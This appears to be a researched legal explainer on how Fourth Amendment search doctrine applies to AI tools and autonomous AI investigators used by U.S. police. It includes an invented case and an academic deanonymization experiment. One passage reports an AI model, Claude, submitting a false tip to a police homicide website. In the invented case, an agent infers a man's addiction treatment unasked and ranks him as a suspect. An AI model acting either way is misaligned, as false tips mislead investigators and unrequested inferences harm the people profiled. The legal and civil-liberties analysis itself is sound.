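# Surveillance law and autonomous AI investigators: what the Fourth Amendment cases can and cannot limit

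## What makes police surveillance a "search"?

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution, in force since 1791, limits the government's power to search people and their property. It is the main constitutional check on police surveillance, and it covers only conduct that courts classify as a "search" or a "seizure". For most of American history, a search meant an officer going through a house or a desk. Over the past century, police have also begun using wiretaps, aircraft, radio beepers, thermal cameras, GPS trackers and phone company records, and judges have had to decide, usually one method at a time, which of these count as searches.

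AI investigators now raise the question again. These are AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that receive an investigative goal and then choose their own steps, query data sources, combine the results and draw conclusions about people. Courts have decided very little about such systems. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described the case law on AI and surveillance as still in its "nascency" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). A judge ruling on an AI investigator would therefore start from older decisions about phone booths, bank records and garbage bags.

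### The text and the order of questions

The first half of the Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from "unreasonable searches and seizures", where "effects" means belongings. The second half governs warrants, the written orders by which a judge authorizes a search. A warrant requires "probable cause" and an officer's sworn statement of the facts, and it must describe "the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be seized". The text does not define a search or say when one requires a warrant, so courts have decided both questions. They have also extended the Amendment, through the Fourteenth, to state and city police, who do most of the policing.

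A court hearing a Fourth Amendment challenge asks four questions in order, starting with whether the government acted at all. A neighbor who reads someone's diary may break other laws, but does not violate the Fourth Amendment unless working for the police. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone-location data held by Google. In his view, the government itself conducts a search when it compels a company to go through a customer's records.

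Next the court asks whether the conduct was a search. If it was not, the inquiry stops there.

If the surveillance was a search, the court asks whether the search was reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime is generally reasonable only if police had a warrant from a judge or magistrate with no stake in the investigation. The exceptions include consent, emergencies and searches that accompany an arrest. To issue a warrant, the magistrate must find probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. (For an arrest, probable cause means a fair probability that the person committed a crime.) The warrant must also state specifically what officers may search and seize, a requirement called particularity, so that they cannot rummage. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard that requires specific facts pointing to a possible crime, more than a hunch. It allows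 an officer to stop and question someone briefly but does not support a search warrant.

Under the exclusionary rule, a court may keep evidence out of a criminal trial if police obtained it through an illegal search, and sometimes if they found it later by following up on that search. The rule is meant to deter police misconduct, and judges weigh that benefit against the loss of reliable evidence. The good-faith exception, which the Court created in *United States v. Leon* (1984), usually lets the evidence in anyway if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be defective. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* lists the situations where the exception does not apply: the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false, the magistrate rubber-stamped the application, the application contained almost no facts, or its defects were so obvious that no reasonable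 officer would have relied on the warrant. These are hard to prove. The trial judge in Okello Chatrie's case found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Amendment but still admitted the location data, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling.

### From trespass to the phone booth

Until 1967 the Court tied the second question to property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had tapped telephone wires without entering anyone's house. A closely divided Court found no search, because the agents had neither trespassed nor taken any physical object. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Amendment had to cover unjustified intrusions on privacy "whatever the means employed". Under the trespass rule, the legality of eavesdropping could depend on whether the listening device physically penetrated the premises. The Court found no search when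 the device stayed outside (*Goldman v. United States*, 1942), but did find one when agents used a device that went in (*Silverman v. United States*, 1961).

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court stopped requiring a trespass for surveillance to count as a search. FBI agents suspected Katz of phoning betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, a federal crime. They watched him, learned that he used a public telephone booth at about the same time each morning, and attached a listening and recording device to the outside of it. The device made six recordings of Katz's end of the conversation, each about three minutes long. An appeals court applied the old rule and upheld his conviction because nothing had physically entered the space he occupied.

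The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so Katz could be seen inside it. The Court replied that he had gone in to keep out "the uninvited ear", and that someone who shuts the door and pays the toll may assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world. The Court wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", so recording the calls was a search whether or not the device pierced the wall.

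The agents had a strong argument that their search was reasonable. They already had strong grounds for suspicion, they recorded only while Katz was in the booth, and they refrained from listening on the one occasion when they picked up another person's words. The Court accepted all this and agreed that a magistrate could have authorized exactly what they did. It still reversed the conviction, because the restraint "was imposed by the agents themselves, not by a judicial officer". Nobody outside the investigation had tested their grounds beforehand, set limits on the recording or received a report afterward. The Court held that searches without a judge's prior approval are unreasonable in themselves, apart from a few established exceptions.

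The majority opinion gave no general formula for recognizing a search, but Justice John Marshall Harlan set out a two-part test in a concurrence that no other justice joined. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and the expectation must be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". A person at home normally meets both requirements. Someone who leaves an object in plain view of outsiders fails the first, and someone who talks in the open, where others can overhear, fails the second.

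The Court later adopted this as its main test, called "reasonable expectation of privacy". In practice the second part decides most cases, and critics, including Gorsuch, object that judges have no sound method for applying it. The property test also still applies, so a physical intrusion on a protected place to obtain information is a search.

### Information given to someone else

*Katz* widened the Fourth Amendment's reach, but two rules that grew out of it leave much modern data unprotected. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they voluntarily give to a business or another person.

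Its first main source is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). In January 1973, responders to a fire at Mitch Miller's rented warehouse in Georgia found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took subpoenas to the presidents of Miller's two banks, demanding all records of his accounts since the previous October. A subpoena is an order to produce documents and, unlike a warrant, doesn't need a judge's approval. The court clerk had issued these in blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. Neither bank told Miller about the subpoenas, and one handed over copies of all his checks and deposit slips from that period, along with financial and monthly statements.

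The Court held that Miller had no protected interest in the bank records. They were the banks' own business records, and a check is an instrument of commerce, not a confidential letter. The depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the other will pass the information to the government. This was so even if the customer had shared the information for a limited purpose and trusted the bank with it, and even though the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep such records, partly for use in criminal investigations. In a footnote, the Court added the reservation that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas and that it was not facing a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters run on "unreviewed executive discretion". The footnote has had little weight since, but the inquiry it describes is fairly close to what a person might fear from software that can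 pull everyone's records at once.

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 essentially in reaction to *Miller*, according to a guide to the law from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The act generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and give them a chance to object before obtaining their records.

The second source is the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her home. She described a car, which police traced to Michael Lee Smith. The next day, the telephone company installed a pen register at their request, without a warrant or court order. A pen register records the numbers dialed from a line but not the conversations. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's, which police used to get a warrant to search his house. There they found a phone book with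 the page turned down at her name.

Applying both halves of Harlan's test, the Court doubted that people expect the numbers they dial to stay secret, since they see long-distance calls listed on their bills. Even if Smith did expect it, society would not accept the expectation as reasonable, because the Court had consistently refused to protect a person's privacy in "information he voluntarily turns over to third parties". Smith argued that the company used automatic switches instead of human operators and did not normally keep records of local calls like this one. The Court answered that the equipment was the modern counterpart of an operator, and that automating the job did not change the constitutional result. It was enough that the company had the means to record the number and was free to do so.

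Three justices dissented. Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that a list of the numbers someone calls can reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the idea of assumed risk. He argued that people who tell a bank or phone company something for one purpose do not agree to its release for every other purpose, and that a person who cannot realistically do without a telephone has not chosen the risk. Marshall's argument about choice has held up better than the majority's answer to it, and a version of it is part of why the Court has since refused to apply the doctrine to phone-location records. But *Miller* and *Smith* remain law. The Congressional Research Service notes that a broad reading of them would leave a potentially vast amount of digital information outside the Amendment, because customers give it to technology companies through ordinary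 use of their products.

### Things in public view

The other rule also comes from *Katz*, where the Court said that "what a person knowingly exposes to the public" gets no Fourth Amendment protection. Under this public-exposure rule, police may observe without a warrant what anyone else could lawfully see.

*California v. Ciraolo* (1986) clarified how much counts as exposed. Police in Santa Clara received an anonymous tip that someone was growing marijuana in a backyard. Two fences, one six feet high and one ten, blocked the view from the ground. Two officers trained to recognize marijuana flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet, saw the plants with the naked eye and photographed the area. They used what they saw to obtain a warrant.

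The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the flight was not a search. It accepted that the yard was part of the protected area around a home, and it did not dispute that the grower wanted privacy. But it reasoned that the plane was in public airspace, where any passenger who glanced down could have seen the same thing. The state appeals court had thought it important that the officers flew there specifically to look into this yard, not on a routine patrol. The Supreme Court called their purpose irrelevant. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that the result rested entirely on the fact that people in general may fly, and that the majority never explained why this should deprive a family of privacy in an enclosed yard. His objection has force because airline passengers do not usually look for a particular garden.

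*California v. Greenwood* (1988) combined the two rules. An investigator in Laguna Beach who suspected Billy Greenwood of drug dealing asked the regular trash collector to pick up his bags from the curb, keep them separate from other people's, and hand them over. Drug-related items in the bags helped police get a warrant to search his house. The Supreme Court reasoned that animals, children, scavengers and snoops can all get at bags on a public street, and that Greenwood had put them out for a third party to take away. He may well have expected nobody to look inside the opaque bags, but the Court held that society would not accept that expectation as reasonable.

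### What follows when there is no search

Once a court decides that police did not conduct a search, it does not consider probable cause, particularity or the exclusionary rule, because these all depend on a search having taken place. Under the Fourth Amendment, police may then do the same thing to anyone, as often as they like, without suspicion or a stated reason. Justice William Brennan's dissent in *Greenwood* described police going through one household's garbage every week for two months, and at least once more a month later, without a warrant and without any court ever finding that they had probable cause. Under the majority's reasoning, they could have done the same to every house on the street.

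The Supreme Court made the same point in *Chatrie*. The dissenters argued that the police request had been limited to the area around a crime scene, but that limit existed only because a warrant set it. If obtaining location data were not a search, the majority wrote, there would be no warrant "(or any other means)" to restrict what police could demand.

That overstates things slightly, since other law can fill part of the gap. Congress did so for bank records, and states may read their own constitutions more strictly. California's courts had forbidden warrantless trash searches years before *Greenwood*, although a later amendment to the state constitution meant that a violation of state law alone no longer kept the evidence out of court. Calling a practice a search also does not ban it. The agents in *Katz* could have done everything they did if they had gone to a magistrate first. The classification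 means that someone outside the investigation examines the reasons and sets the limits before the search starts.

In the cases where no such person was involved, the labor required did much to limit the surveillance. The Santa Clara officers had to find a plane and fly it over one yard, and the Laguna Beach police had to collect and sort the bags by hand. An AI investigator working through records that people have already given to companies needs almost none of that labor. If its queries are not searches, little besides any applicable statutes limits how many people it looks into.

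## What do AI investigators do today, and how autonomous are they?

Most of the AI that American police use today is less autonomous than an AI investigator. The products differ in how much they leave the officer to decide. Retrieval software finds what an officer asks for. Analysis software reviews evidence police have gathered and suggests leads, links or suspects the officer did not ask about. Only an AI investigator plans its own chain of queries, using each result to choose the next query. By 2026 departments were using many retrieval and analysis tools, but the best-documented product approaching an AI investigator was still in testing in August.

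Vendors' labels are a poor guide to these levels. TRULEO calls its Analyst product "agentic" and says on the product's page, *TRULEO Analyst*, that more than 1,100 agencies trust it. But the product is for police chiefs and their staff, who use it for work such as monthly crime reports and accreditation paperwork.

### Software that finds what an officer asks for

A plate-reader network is a set of linked roadside cameras that log passing vehicles in a database police can query. Courts ruled on such queries in autumn 2026. The best-known network belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with cameras in more than 6,000 communities. In its simplest use, an officer enters a plate number and gets back the times and places cameras recorded it.

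In August 2025 Flock announced a search tool that accepts ordinary language. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that it returns a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. Officers have also used Flock's FreeForm feature to look for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* counted at least hundreds of such searches, including "person on skateboard", and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. This is still retrieval, because the officer decides what to look for, but the officer no longer needs to know of a particular car first.

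Other platforms search many databases with one request. Flock's Nova, which the company was offering through a waitlist, connects the systems an agency already uses. *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* (404 Media) reported, based on leaked audio, that Flock had a larger aim, which was to "jump from LPR [license plate reader] to person" using people-lookup tools, data brokers and data from breaches. San Diego police signed up for a Nova pilot but had not activated it by late April 2026, and their plan left out plate-reader data, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arkansas is building a cloud platform to connect police data across the state and support AI analysis of it, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

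### Software that suggests leads

Longeye, a San Francisco company's tool for detectives, has the most detailed public record of use. Its chief executive, Guillaume Delépine, told the Washington Post that in the first months of 2026 it processed 25 million files for 35 local, state and federal agencies, which he equated to about 34 years of detective time (*Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, as published in The Indiana Lawyer). These are the company's own figures.

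Police upload jail calls, interviews, documents and phone data to Longeye, much of it obtained with warrants. Longeye transcribes and translates the material, builds timelines and maps, picks out patterns and key moments, and links each finding to its source. Oklahoma City detective Lauren Cunningham said it cut the time she spent on murder suspects' jail calls from about 20 hours a week to under five. A colleague used it to translate ten calls and found a confession in a child rape case. Oklahoma's prison system, which is testing the tool, monitors nearly 50 million minutes of calls a year, or about 95 years of audio.

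Longeye works only on what police upload to a case file and cannot look for more data, so it clearly falls short of being an AI investigator. Courts have tested it very little because most cases in which police used it have not finished. Courts also may not always learn that police used it. Cunningham said the tool would count as "work product", like other organizing tools, and that police would probably not have to disclose it.

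Closure, a competing product, goes further and can suggest alternative theories and suspects after reviewing the evidence, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026). Anchorage police tested it for four months, mainly on jail calls, before the city approved a five-year, $375,000 contract. The police chief, Sean Case, said in Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police adopt AI to analyze investigative data* that detectives on some cases had been listening to more than 1,000 hours of calls to find a word, a name or a threat. Closure's chief executive, Aaron Zelinger, says the company does not want AI "automating law enforcement decisions" and expects detectives to return to the original evidence. Returning to the evidence limits the software's role, but a detective who has read a list of suspects is still likely to look at those people first.

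Plate-reader tools are also moving from retrieving data to analyzing it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has drawn attention to Flock features that alert police when suspect vehicles appear in several states and that find vehicles often seen together. The group points out that the second feature tracks whom people associate with. TRULEO sells what it calls "agentic" plate-reader analysis, which it says can detect drug convoys, trace vehicles linked to an abandoned car and spot departures from someone's usual movements. The company says hundreds of agencies use its wider platform, though not necessarily the plate-reader tool. Its press release describes bounded tasks with outputs for a person to check, so "analysis" is a fairer label than "agentic." A customer quoted in the release praises the software for an even simpler task, quickly searching seven plates.

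### Software that plans its own queries

In August 2026 WIRED reported on a Flock system called OS Investigate, which its reporters reconstructed from files exposed through Flock's login pages. According to The Next Web's summary, *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the tool can combine vehicle sightings with case files, arrest records, 911 logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. An officer supplies a place, a period and a behavior, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 dealt with patterns and 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. One was for flagging vehicles that had visited three or more shops in three days. Another was for finding people arrested more than twice in two years, mapping their homes and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them.

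OS Investigate can therefore begin without a suspect, or even a crime, and end with names, addresses, relatives and online accounts. It is less clear how far the software chooses its own steps, since the prompts lay out much of the work and the exposed files did not include the model's underlying instructions. Flock did not dispute the features, but said the tool was in development with a small group of police partners and might change before any wider release.

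A second product, CoAnalyst360, fits the definition as its maker describes it. Penlink, which sells software to investigators, says that CoAnalyst360 turns an investigative objective into connected tasks for several AI agents and carries them out across multiple sources, with an analyst reviewing the work. The only evidence for this is Penlink's marketing text, *CoAnalyst360 Multi-Agent AI Platform for Investigative Questions*, which gives no figures for police use.

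| Product | What it does | Level | Police use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate and FreeForm search | Finds vehicles or images that match a request | Retrieval | Widespread |
| Flock Nova | Searches an agency's systems together | Retrieval, some analysis | San Diego pilot not active in April 2026 |
| Longeye | Translates, organizes and finds patterns in uploaded files | Analysis | 35 agencies, early 2026 |
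| Closure | Searches case evidence, can propose suspects | Analysis | Several years' contract in Anchorage |
| TRULEO plate-reader tool | Finds convoys and unusual movements | Analysis | Number of users unknown |
| Flock OS Investigate | Goes from a behavior pattern to named people | Close to an AI investigator | In testing, August 2026 |
| Penlink CoAnalyst360 | Plans and runs multi-step work from a goal | AI investigator, by the vendor's description | Unknown |

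Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University who studies police technology, warns of what he calls "agentic policing". He expects police to put all their data on a case into an AI model, ask for the most likely suspect, and then work backward to check the answer. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he told Stateline. The episode notes for *Flock is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Ferguson, describe his account as theoretical rather than about a tool in active use.

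A related change has already begun in how police reports are written. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) argues that reasonable suspicion and probable cause have historically rested on officers' detailed factual accounts. He writes that "AI-generative suspicion" starts to replace those accounts when software drafts the report. An AI investigator would extend the problem to the investigation itself.

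Ferguson somewhat overstates how new it is to start with an answer, because a DNA database match also gives police a name before they have a case. But a DNA match rests on one kind of evidence that an expert can explain in court, while a model's ranking may rest on hundreds of records of uneven quality. The detective checking that ranking may find support for almost any name near the top. Vendors reply that officers remain responsible for verifying the software's output, but mistakes do get through. The podcast's notes also correct the story of a New Orleans man whom AI misidentified and whose charges were dropped.

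General-purpose AI models that police don't run can also send them information. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't cover such private research, just as it generally doesn't cover a neighbor's snooping.

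### Experiments on identifying people

Academic experiments give a better measure of what such agents can do. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could put real names to online accounts. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so they knew the right answers. A language model summarized each person's posts, including traits it inferred from them, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. The agent received the summary and could search the web.

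It correctly named 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, and the researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours. They observe that a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues, and that the change is in the cost.

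The agent would probably identify fewer than 67% of people who are trying to hide, because the users in this test had published their identities and, according to the researchers, were much easier to identify than most. In smaller tests on Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%. The team also tried real, partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released. Given 33 of them, the agent offered 11 names. The researchers judged nine correct but had no certain way to check. An earlier experiment by a researcher named Li had recovered six identities from 24 of the same interviews.

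In a separate experiment on scale, the researchers had software search about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts of people from 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the system set so that only one answer in a hundred was wrong, it found 45% of the accounts, against 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models. A larger pool of candidates gave people only modest protection. With one answer in ten allowed to be wrong, the system found 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

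These error rates would not carry over directly to a criminal investigation, because everyone the researchers looked for in the LinkedIn test was in the pool. Lermen and colleagues point out that if a true match is very unlikely to exist, any name the system offers is probably wrong. Police often face that situation, since the person who committed the crime may not be in the data.

### What changes for a court

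The most obvious change is that police could afford to investigate far more people. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, an agency could try to identify 10,000 people for $10,000 to $40,000, so cost would no longer give police a practical reason to wait until they suspected someone.

An AI investigator also chooses what to look at next. An officer who picks a target can later explain the choice to a judge, but a detective using an agent may know only the goal it was given and the answer it returned. Existing controls mostly assume that a person is doing the searching. In August 2026 Flock announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said it would require officers to attach case codes to their searches by the end of the year. Critics say such rules may miss a tool that generates its own leads.

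Combining records and drawing inferences from them produces information that no single record contains. A license plate sighting places a car on a road, and an address book lists a phone number. Together with enough other records, these can suggest where someone worships, whom they are sleeping with or what illness they have. The software may be wrong about any of this, and the person may never learn that it made an inference.

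The last feature is retention. Anchorage keeps plate-reader data for 14 days, lets fewer than ten employees search it and requires a criminal investigation for any historical search, according to the chief's presentation to the city, *Advanced crime response and Officer Safety* (Case, 2026). Flock cut its default retention period to seven days. Retention limits like these require deleting the raw sightings, but not necessarily a timeline or list of suspects that software has already made from them.

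### An invented case: five warehouse burglaries

The following case is invented. It goes further than any documented police use, but police can already obtain each kind of data in it.

Over six weeks, someone breaks into five warehouses in the same county at night and steals power tools. The detective has no suspect. Her only instruction to an AI investigator connected to her department's systems is to find out who committed the burglaries.

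The agent starts with the plate-reader network. It finds 60 vehicles that passed near at least two of the warehouses on the nights in question and retrieves a month of movements for each. It then searches location records that the department buys from a data broker. The records come from phone apps and carry no names, so the agent finds where each phone that was near a warehouse stays overnight and matches that address to a resident.

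Next it searches a copy of a phone that police seized with a warrant months earlier in an unrelated drug case. Two of the drivers appear in the contacts. It also reads public social media posts and concludes that a pseudonymous account selling used power tools belongs to one of those two.

Another driver's car and phone stop at the same address on most weekday mornings. The agent infers that he is a patient at the addiction clinic there. It treats this as a sign that he may need money and moves him up its ranking.

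The detective receives a list of eight names, each with a score and a short explanation. Third is the clinic patient, whom the detective had never heard of. She did not ask the agent to look into anyone's health. The department's system stores the list along with the movement histories of all 60 vehicles.

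## What did courts decide about thermal imagers, beepers and GPS trackers?

In four cases between 1983 and 2012, the Supreme Court ruled on devices that gave officers information they would otherwise have had to get by watching in person or entering a building. In all four, officers used the device on people they already suspected. The justices therefore did not have to decide how the Fourth Amendment applies when police start with data and search it for a suspect, as an AI investigator can.

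### A beeper on public roads

A beeper is a battery-powered radio transmitter whose signal police can follow with a receiver. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Knotts* (1983) began when the manufacturer 3M reported that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals useful for making drugs. Minnesota officers found that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper in a five-gallon container of chloroform and followed the container after Armstrong bought it.

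Armstrong delivered the container to Darryl Petschen, who drove it into Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers stopped following him by eye and, at about the same time, lost the signal. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked up the signal again, now stationary, at a secluded cabin that Knotts occupied. The officers watched the cabin on and off for three days, then obtained a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

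All nine justices agreed that following the beeper was not a search, though only five joined Justice William Rehnquist's opinion. Rehnquist applied the public-exposure rule to driving, writing that people on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements because they reveal their route, stops and destination to "anyone who wanted to look". A police car trailing Petschen at a distance could have seen him arrive with the container. The Court conceded that these officers had lost sight of him and could not have found the cabin by sight alone, but thought this made no difference. It compared the beeper with what some officer could in principle have seen, and gave no weight to how hard that would have been.

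Knotts argued that a ruling for the government would permit "twenty-four hour surveillance of any citizen of this country" without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that it saw little sign of such abuse, and that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" eventually occurred, there would be "time enough then to determine whether different constitutional principles may be applicable". The Court did not say what would count as a dragnet.

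The Court also stressed that nothing showed the officers had relied on the signal after the container came to rest, or had learned anything from it about the inside of the cabin. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, objected to the opinion's broader remark that nothing in the Fourth Amendment stopped police from using technology to enhance their natural senses. He pointed out that the Court had held otherwise in *Katz*, the phone booth case.

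### A beeper inside a house

A year after *Knotts*, the Supreme Court considered the use of a beeper inside a private home in *United States v. Karo* (1984). An informant told federal drug agents that James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from him to extract cocaine from imported clothing. With the informant's consent, the agents replaced one of the ten cans with their own, which contained a beeper. Over more than four months, the ether moved through three houses and two storage facilities before it reached a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. The agents kept their distance there to avoid being noticed, and used the beeper to confirm on two separate days that the can was still inside. They cited this when they applied for a warrant, and the search turned up cocaine.

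Six justices held that planting the beeper was not a search. The can did not belong to the suspects at the time, and handing it over with the beeper unmonitored gave the government no information. The Court said that only an actual invasion of privacy counts as a search. Otherwise, a police officer who walked down a street carrying a powerful microphone would be searching every house on it, even with the microphone switched off.

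Seven justices held, however, that monitoring the beeper once the can was in the house was a search. An agent who slipped into the house to check for the can would plainly have needed a warrant, so the Court treated learning the same fact electronically in the same way. It accepted that the intrusion was much smaller than a full search, but still refused to let the government determine without any Fourth Amendment check whether an article "or a person, for that matter" is in someone's home at a particular time.

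The government argued that officers cannot know in advance whether a beeper will end up indoors, so they would need a warrant nearly every time. It also argued that no warrant could describe the place to be searched when the purpose of the beeper was to find that place. The Court was not troubled by the prospect of many warrants, and it said that a warrant could describe the object carrying the beeper, the reasons for using it and the length of the surveillance instead of the place.

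The protection depended on how precisely the beeper located the ether, a limit that matters for location data generally. At the second storage facility, the equipment showed only that the ether was somewhere in the building, and agents found the right locker by its smell. The Court held that monitoring the beeper was not a search of the locker because the signal revealed nothing about that locker in particular. It added that the monitoring would have been a search if the signal had been precise enough to identify the locker.

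The defendants won on the principle, but the evidence was still admitted because six justices found the warrant application strong enough without the indoor readings. Agents had tracked the truck to Taos on public roads and had seen the windows of the house wide open on a cold day. Stevens dissented from that part. He argued that the agents would never have found the second storage facility without the beeper, and that learning the can had left a house also told them something about the house. His criticism is fair, because the majority judged each reading separately even though the agents had used the readings together.

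### Heat from a house

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a device that agents had used from outside a home. William Elliott, an Interior Department agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his unit of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growing usually requires high-intensity lamps, which give off heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and another agent spent a few minutes scanning the building from a car with a thermal imager, which converts infrared radiation into an image that shows hot areas as white and cool ones as black. The scan showed that the garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of Kyllo's home and much warmer than the neighboring units. Elliott used this, along with informants' tips and utility bills, to get a warrant, and agents found more than 100 plants.

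The Court held, five to four, that the scan was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion acknowledged the common criticism that the reasonable-expectation test is circular, but said there was a firmer baseline for the inside of a home. The rule has three elements, and Kyllo's case met all three.

Police must have used "sense-enhancing technology", a term the Court didn't define. Stevens, in dissent, thought it far too broad. It would seem to cover a machine that did the job of a drug-sniffing dog, even though the Court had already held that a sniff by a real dog is not a search.

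Police must also have obtained information about the interior of the home that they could otherwise have obtained only by physically entering a protected area. Any such information is enough. The government argued that the imager had revealed no "intimate details", and Scalia answered that all details are intimate in a home. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house. He also thought that a rule based on intimacy would be unworkable, because officers could not know before a scan what it would pick up. The crude imager in this case might show when someone took a nightly bath, while a far better device might show only that a closet light was on.

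The dissent pointed out that a passerby might notice a warm house from the way snow melted on its roof. Scalia replied that nobody outside could have judged the relative heat of Kyllo's home that night without the imager. He added that an unlawful method does not become lawful because police could have learned the same thing another way. That reasoning is in tension with *Knotts*, where the Court relied on the fact that police could have learned the same information by following the suspect's car.

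The last element is that the technology was "not in general public use". The Court qualified this condition with "at least", so it did not decide whether using a common device could also be a search, but the wording leaves room for protection to shrink as a device becomes more common.

Stevens also found the rule too narrow because it covered only homes. He thought it should also cover devices that gave police the equivalent of being present in an office or a phone booth.

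#### Can an inference be a search?

The justices disagreed most sharply over what the imager had revealed. Stevens argued that it had measured only the outside of the house. The officers inferred from the warm walls that someone was growing marijuana inside, and he thought it "quite absurd" to call their thought processes a search, whether they guessed right or wrong. Officers draw equally indirect conclusions from garbage, dialed phone numbers and utility records. He wrote that if information "regarding" a home included anything an observer could deduce about it, an officer who used an infrared camera to see a man carry a pizza through a side door at night would be searching the house by concluding that someone inside liked pizza. He accused the majority of assuming, for the first time in the Court's history, that an inference could violate the Fourth Amendment.

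Scalia objected that Stevens's reasoning would permit the very devices Stevens said he opposed, because radar or ultrasound that could see through a wall would also produce data for someone to interpret rather than a finished photograph. He also cited *Karo*, where the Court had found a search even though agents had "inferred" from a radio signal that the can was in the house.

Stevens replied in a footnote that Scalia had misread him. He meant that an inference cannot itself be a search, not that an inference excuses one. In *Karo*, the illegal act was monitoring the beeper, regardless of what the agents thought afterward. Scalia answered in his own footnote that if Stevens meant only that an inference is not a search, "we certainly agree", but that this had no bearing on whether measuring the heat was a search.

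In *Kyllo*, all nine justices accepted that drawing a conclusion is not in itself a search, but they split over whether the measurement was one. After *Kyllo*, police cannot defend a measurement that reaches into a home by saying that the data needed interpreting, but they can freely draw conclusions from information they obtained lawfully.

Much therefore depends on how police obtained the information, as the utility bills in the same case show. Investigators had subpoenaed the bills, which, like the heat readings, helped them infer what was going on inside Kyllo's home. No justice suggested that getting the bills was a search. An AI agent that went through a power company's records and picked out probable marijuana growers would reach the same sort of conclusion as Elliott without pointing a device at a house.

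### Twenty-eight days of GPS tracking

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones* (2012), federal agents and Washington police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. A judge issued a warrant allowing them to attach a GPS tracker to his wife's Jeep, which he drove, but they had to do it within 10 days and inside the District of Columbia. They attached it on the 11th day, in Maryland. The government admitted this but argued that it had not needed a warrant.

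The tracker reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet for 28 days, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The trial judge excluded the readings from Jones's home garage and, relying on *Knotts*, admitted those from public roads. The data connected Jones to a house containing $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine, and he received a life sentence. An appeals court reversed his conviction.

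All nine justices agreed that Jones had been the target of a search, but they "splintered" over what the search consisted of, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*.

Scalia, writing for five justices, based the decision on the government's physical intrusion on the Jeep. The government had "physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information", and a vehicle is one of the "effects" the Amendment protects. The majority explained in a footnote that a trespass counts as a search only if its purpose is to obtain information, and that obtaining information counts as a search only if police do it through a trespass or an invasion of privacy.

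The majority said that *Katz* had added the reasonable-expectation test to the old property test without replacing it. This let the Court leave the beeper cases in place. Karo had accepted a can that already had a beeper in it, whereas Jones already had the Jeep when agents attached the tracker. Surveillance by electronic signals alone, with no trespass, would still fall under *Katz*. Scalia conceded that four weeks of such tracking might be unconstitutional, but said the Court did not need to decide that. The Court also did not decide whether attaching a tracker always requires a warrant, since the government had not argued in the appeals court that a warrantless search would be reasonable.

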